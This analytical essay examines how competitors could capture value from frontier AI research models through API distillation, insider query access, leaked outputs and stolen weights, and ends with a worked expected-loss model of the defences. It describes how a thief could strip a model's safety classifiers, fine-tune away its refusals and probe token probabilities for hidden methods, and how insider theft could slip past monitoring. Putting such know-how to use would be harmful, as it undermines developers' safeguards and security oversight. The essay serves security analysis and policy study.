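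Customers and governments left out of a restricted release also have reason to ask for access. Researchers and companies outside Project Glasswing had to look for software flaws with weaker public models. OpenAI says it is working to extend Daybreak, its programme that gives vetted security specialists less restricted tools. Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but two months later it was selling Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards.

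Delaney and colleagues think companies may become more reluctant to release models that substantially speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit. Anthropic's restriction on AI development work in Fable 5 is a small step in this direction.

In the near future, developers seem most likely to use their best models themselves first, then sell them later or in a restricted form. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in 2026. Developers would have more reason to withhold a fully automated researcher altogether.

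### How internal research reaches rivals indirectly

Rivals may eventually benefit from a model they can't query. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because how a company uses its best systems affects what it later sells. An automated researcher used internally might write better training tasks, fix the training code, or act as the teacher for a smaller model. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their largest models in-house and sell cheaper ones distilled from them.

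GPT-6.2 Astra, to which Codex contributed ideas by some team members' account, is already a modest example, because API customers can now query it.

Some ability is likely to disappear at each step. Suppose the internal model scores 80 on a test of research skill, and both the current public model and the rival's model score 40. The company distils the internal model into a new public one that scores 72. The rival then distils the new public model and closes 60% of the gap:

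40 + 0.6 × (72 − 40) = 59.2

The rival has closed 48% of its original gap with the internal model. It also had to wait for the release and then train its student, and by then the company may have a better internal model.

The rival gets better behaviour this way. Its student might write cleaner experiment code or notice more often that a result is suspicious. But the rival doesn't get the methods that produced the improvement. Suppose the internal researcher discovers that presenting the training data in a different order halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The company can use this to build a much better public model for the same money. When a customer asks that model to repair a crashed program, the answer doesn't reveal the order of the model's training data. The rival's student may improve by learning from such answers, but the rival's next large training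 run will cost as much as before.

Some methods could still leak. If the company trained the public model on records of its internal research, the model might suggest some of the company's techniques to a customer with a similar problem.

### Query access from within

Staff and contractors can query internal models that are unavailable to customers. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators roughly how many people can query an internal model, how many can fine-tune it, and how many can access its weights. A dishonest employee who can only query the model, or an outsider who controls an employee's account, can still do most of what an API customer can. Either might also reach test versions that lack the usual safety filters.

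The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview had this kind of access through a contractor. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. There was no sign that the group had got beyond the contractor's environment into Anthropic's own systems.

The scale of internal use could make theft of outputs hard to spot. If an insider ran 30 extra agents alongside the 30,000 or so on Anthropic's main internal platform, traffic there would rise by about 0.1%. At one exchange every 30 seconds per agent, those 30 agents would produce about 3.6 million exchanges in six weeks, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February.

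A developer has more control over insiders than over customers, because it knows who the insiders are, can log everything they do, and can limit each person to the models their job requires. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But monitoring designed to catch dangerous agents may miss an employee who saves useful transcripts. In its February risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

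### What isolating the weights leaves open

In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work.

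Limits on how much data can leave a cluster make it much harder to copy out a large file. They do less to contain research output, because researchers have to get results out of the cluster to use them. Suppose a company lets 1 gigabyte a day leave the systems that hold its model. A 1-terabyte weights file would take about 1,000 days to copy. The text of 3.6 million exchanges with the model, at 8 kilobytes each, would take 29 days. A ten-page description of a better training method might be 30 kilobytes and would take about three seconds.

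A company could isolate research output as well, for example by letting staff read results only on secure machines and showing each team only what it needs. But a team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them, so the company would lose some of the speed that made the automated researcher valuable.

Reports to outsiders can also reveal research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should publish more about their internal models, including how those models relate to public ones and what work they do. They acknowledge that such details could expose proprietary methods or alert competitors to a new training run long before release. They propose publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and auditors in confidence. METR's redacted assessment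 of Anthropic followed a similar approach.

An automated researcher's output is more sensitive than a chatbot's because it consists largely of ideas, code and experimental results that a competitor could use directly. If the weights are secure but the output is not, a competitor can't run the researcher but may still get many of its discoveries.

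## What stolen weights add, and how to weigh the defences

A competitor that steals an automated researcher's weights can set it to work on the competitor's own problems, while one that obtains only its output is limited to the work the owner chose. The weights are clearly worth more than the output, but how much more depends on what the thief can do that a customer or distiller can't, and on what the thief still has to supply itself.

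### What possession gives a thief

Many of a developer's safeguards are programs separate from the weights. They run on the developer's servers and check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. Someone who stole the weights of Claude Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5, the same model with fewer classifiers around it. The thief could also read the model's full reasoning, because Anthropic summarises and encrypts it only after the model has written it.

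Training teaches the model itself to refuse some requests, but a thief can usually undo this by fine-tuning the stolen copy on examples in which it complies. This takes far less data than distillation.

The thief also avoids paying the owner's prices. Suppose 16 chips, rented at $2.50 an hour each, can run 100 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The chips would cost $960 a day, or $9.60 per agent, compared with about $86 per agent at the API price used earlier.

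Secrecy may matter more than the savings. A thief can show the model the thief's entire codebase and best ideas without revealing them to a competitor. The model's owner also can't close the thief's account or slip a plausible bug into the thief's training code.

A thief can also continue training from the point where the owner stopped. The stolen model already succeeds as often as the owner's, so the thief can skip imitation and go straight to reinforcement learning. The thief can then use the researcher's discoveries to improve the researcher itself, but a rival that rents its researcher can't. Cunningham and colleagues' formula for recursive self-improvement is *a* + (*b* × *c*). If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.5, and *c* is 1 for anyone who holds the weights and has enough chips to retrain them, the total is 1.1, so acceleration could sustain itself. For the renter, *c* is zero and the total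 is 0.6.

Distillation produces a better student when it uses the teacher's full token probabilities. An API customer may need thousands of queries to estimate a single probability, but a thief with the weights can compute the probability of every possible next token in one pass. The thief could use these probabilities to train a smaller model that needs fewer chips. The thief could also train one copy of the stolen model to write kernels and another to filter data, then distil both back into the original. This would probably work well, because on-policy distillation is most reliable when the teacher is a retrained copy of the student.

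Finally, the owner can't get the stolen copy back. The owner can fix the flaw that let the thief in, but the thief can keep using the copy, sell it or publish it.

### What the thief still lacks

Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, and more to keep track of what the agents are doing. On the assumptions above, 1,000 agents would occupy 160 chips and 30,000 would occupy 4,800. Most companies that train large models could spare 160. The shortage of chips would be a bigger problem when the agents needed to run experiments.

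To turn the stolen weights into a working researcher, the thief also needs a program to run the model, software that connects it to tools, and instructions that suit it. Good engineers could write all of this, probably with the stolen model's help. They would find it much harder to recreate the owner's training data, reinforcement learning environments and records of failed experiments.

A stolen model also ages. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But the gap looks larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved:

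| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff | 85% |

A thief that took Mythos 5 just before Model 2 arrived could therefore fall noticeably behind in research within weeks. The test probably exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. A thief that still had access to Anthropic's systems could also take Model 2.

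### Whether weights reveal how to build the next model

A model's weight file reveals some of its developer's methods. The sizes of its tables of numbers show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. If the developer had invented a more efficient kind of layer, a competent engineer could probably work out much of the design. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but they don't estimate how much. They conclude that a company that wants to protect its methods has to secure its weights to a suitable level first, then add further measures.

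Other methods leave no obvious trace in the finished weights. The weights don't record the order in which the developer presented the training data, or the experiments that failed, so the thief would have a very good model but little idea why it had cost so little to train.

This changes if the developer trained the model on the company's own code and research notes. The model might then reproduce part of the training program, or suggest an unpublished technique to someone working on a problem where it applies. A developer has some reason to train a model this way, because it makes the model a better assistant for work on the company's code. But an agent can also read the relevant files at the start of each task, which keeps their contents out of the weights. Stealing the weights would then give a thief a capable researcher but none of the company's unpublished work.

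An API customer could discover some of the same secrets by prompting the model. If the model can write something for a thief, it can in principle write it for a customer who sends the same input. Researchers have already recovered passages of training text word for word by prompting language models. But a thief can remove the model's refusals and try millions of prompts without anyone noticing.

It can also test its guesses. Suppose the thief suspects that the developer used one of two learning-rate schedules, which set how much the weights change at each stage of training. It writes a sentence describing each schedule and has the model calculate the log probability of both. If the results are −12.1 and −18.4, the model considers the first sentence about 545 times as likely:

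e^(−12.1 + 18.4) = e^6.3 ≈ 545

The difference might only reflect what public papers recommend. The thief would therefore repeat the test on a model that had never seen the company's files and compare the results. An API customer who gets no token probabilities can't run this test directly.

Even then, the thief might be wrong. Models invent convincing technical details, and checking a supposed secret could take an expensive training run.

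There is little direct evidence on how much a thief would learn in this way. Researchers could test this by training an open model on a fictional laboratory's records, including several invented discoveries. They would give one team API access to the model and another team its weights, then count how many discoveries each team recovered. The result would probably depend heavily on how often each discovery appeared in the training data, since models memorise repeated text more easily.

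For now, a rival that mainly wants a company's methods might do better to approach its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who considered human intelligence operations highly feasible for attackers at every level of resources. They also warn that employees may accidentally reveal something in a casual conversation or a conference talk. But if a company trains its automated researcher on its own research, it should protect the weights at least as well as it protects that research anywhere else.

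### How well developers protect the weights

RAND defined five security levels in 2024, according to the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies when the model is a top priority |

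The last two levels differ mostly in effort. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the top level as protection that could plausibly stop institutions whose expertise is years ahead of publicly known methods. An automated researcher could easily become a top priority for such an institution. But some companies have more basic problems. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although companies will probably restrict them to data centres.

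Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. A second employee has to approve access to weights, for example, and only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold them. Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. But the standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten other groups with similar resources. ASL-3 seems close to RAND's third level, but weaker against insiders.

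Anthropic had not closed these gaps by August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's second risk report, Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently withstand such attackers. The risk report lists ten security controls but redacts its caveats on six, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

As of February, Anthropic had added no weight security in response to its models' research ability. It listed its controls against theft under the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Under automated research, it listed only monitoring of what its models could do and checks for dangerous goals. In practice, Claude Opus 4.6 was no less protected, because the same controls protect its weights whatever the reason for them.

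Anthropic does plan more for the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Mowshowitz quotes four measures that the company intends to complete by then. Two of them bear directly on theft:

- "Moonshot" research projects to find unusually strong protection against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious insiders.

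The first is a promise to finish research projects, not to reach a particular level of protection, so a company could keep it and still be vulnerable. Mowshowitz thinks the four measures would not be enough even if Anthropic achieved them all, and that it is not close to doing so. The measures may already be due, since METR's best guess in November was that the pace had doubled.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied security to a model's research ability in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI required its "High" security standard once a model helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. If a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommended roughly RAND's third security level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and the fourth for models that can fully automate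 a research team's work. Either company may have changed its requirements since.

These rules do little about distillation, and RAND's security levels don't cover it either. Anthropic plans four measures for its research threshold, but none of them limits distillation or a competitor's use of the API for research. The closest is a plan to get better at finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's own models.

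*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* assesses distillation separately. It counts an attack as successful if the distiller collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the model trained on them improves on agentic tests of coding, hacking or biology. AI research is not a separate category, though coding covers much of it.

To test its defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its own service. One defence uses a smaller model to replace the comments Fable 5 makes between tool calls with shorter paraphrases, if they are 50 to 500 tokens long. Together with summarised reasoning, this clearly reduced what the fine-tuned models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. At the time, Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. It reported its much larger reductions in harvested data in October.

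### A worked comparison

A simple model can show how the value of each defence depends on the others. The numbers below are invented.

Let V be what full possession of the model would be worth to a rival, and p the chance that the rival steals the weights. Let s be the share of V that it can get without theft, by using or distilling the model. If the rival steals the weights, the owner loses V. If it doesn't, the owner still loses s × V. The expected loss is

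L = V[p + (1 − p)s]

Suppose the owner sells the model through an API, with p at 0.3 and s at 0.6. The expected loss is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 of V. For a model used only internally, s might be 0.05. It should not be zero, because outsiders sometimes gain access to restricted models, as they did with Mythos Preview in April.

| Model | Improvement | Loss before | Loss after | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
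| Sold through an API | Cut p from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.72V | 0.64V | 0.08V |
| Sold through an API | Cut s from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.72V | 0.51V | 0.21V |
| Internal only | Cut p from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.335V | 0.145V | 0.19V |
| Internal only | Cut s from 0.05 to 0 | 0.335V | 0.30V | 0.035V |

The owner gains more from restricting access and outputs for the model on sale, but more from securing the weights for the internal model. More generally, a small cut in p saves V(1 − s) per unit, and a small cut in s saves V(1 − p). For cuts of equal size and cost, the owner should start with the weights when s is less than p, and with access when s is greater.

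The two defences will rarely have equal drawbacks, however. Strict access controls reduce sales and annoy honest customers, while strict weight security slows researchers. An owner could reasonably choose the cut that saves 0.08V if the other would cost it half its revenue.

The two defences also make each other more valuable. For the model on sale, cutting both p to 0.1 and s to 0.3 saves 0.35V, whereas the savings from making each cut alone add up to only 0.29V. Stopping theft does less good if the rival can get most of the value through the API anyway, and restricting the API does less good if the rival is likely to steal the model.

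### How the comparison changes with other assumptions

The formula treats p and s as independent, but a rival that loses its API access has more reason to break in, as Anthropic acknowledges in its August report. Stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation therefore make theft relatively more attractive. The chance of theft may also rise if attackers use AI models, including Anthropic's own, to get into its systems, which Anthropic now has to consider.

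This doesn't necessarily make access controls a bad idea. In the example, cutting s from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the expected loss as long as the chance of theft stays below 0.6, twice its original value. Withdrawing the model from sale, which cuts s to 0.05, reduces the loss as long as the chance of theft stays below about 0.71. For a model that is already internal, though, cutting s from 0.05 to 0 would increase the expected loss if it raised the chance of theft even slightly, from 0.3 to more than 0.335.

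A thief that is short of chips also gets less than V. If it can realise only 70% of the value, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.1 saves 0.02V for the model on sale instead of 0.08V, because theft adds little to the 60% it can get without stealing the weights. If it could realise less than 60%, the API might be worth more to it than the weights, since the API comes with the owner's chips. For the internal model, the same cut in p still saves 0.13V at 70%, so weight security remains the priority.

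The least certain number is probably s, because a student's share of the model's capability can differ from its share of the model's value. A student that scores 60% as well as its teacher on a research test might be worth only 20% as much, if the value lies in making discoveries first. With s at 0.2, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.1 saves 0.16V, while halving s saves only 0.07V, so weight security becomes the priority even for a model on sale.

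How much it matters to be first depends on how fast AI is improving. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says the scenario most relevant to its decisions is one in which automated research multiplies effective scale by something like 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. Even at the bottom of that range, with steady exponential growth, a rival four months behind would face a tenfold gap in effective scale, since 1,000^(4/12) = 10. Four months is roughly the lag that Epoch AI measured for open models in May. At that pace, a distilled model would lose much of its value before its developer had finished training it. Stolen weights would lose value just as fast unless the thief could use them to drive its own research, which depends on its chips.

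An owner also faces many rivals, and the numbers differ for each. A state intelligence agency might have a good chance of stealing the weights, while a small company might have almost none but could still open API accounts. If the company has a 0.02 chance of stealing the weights and can get 60% of the value without theft, even perfect weight security would save only 0.008V.
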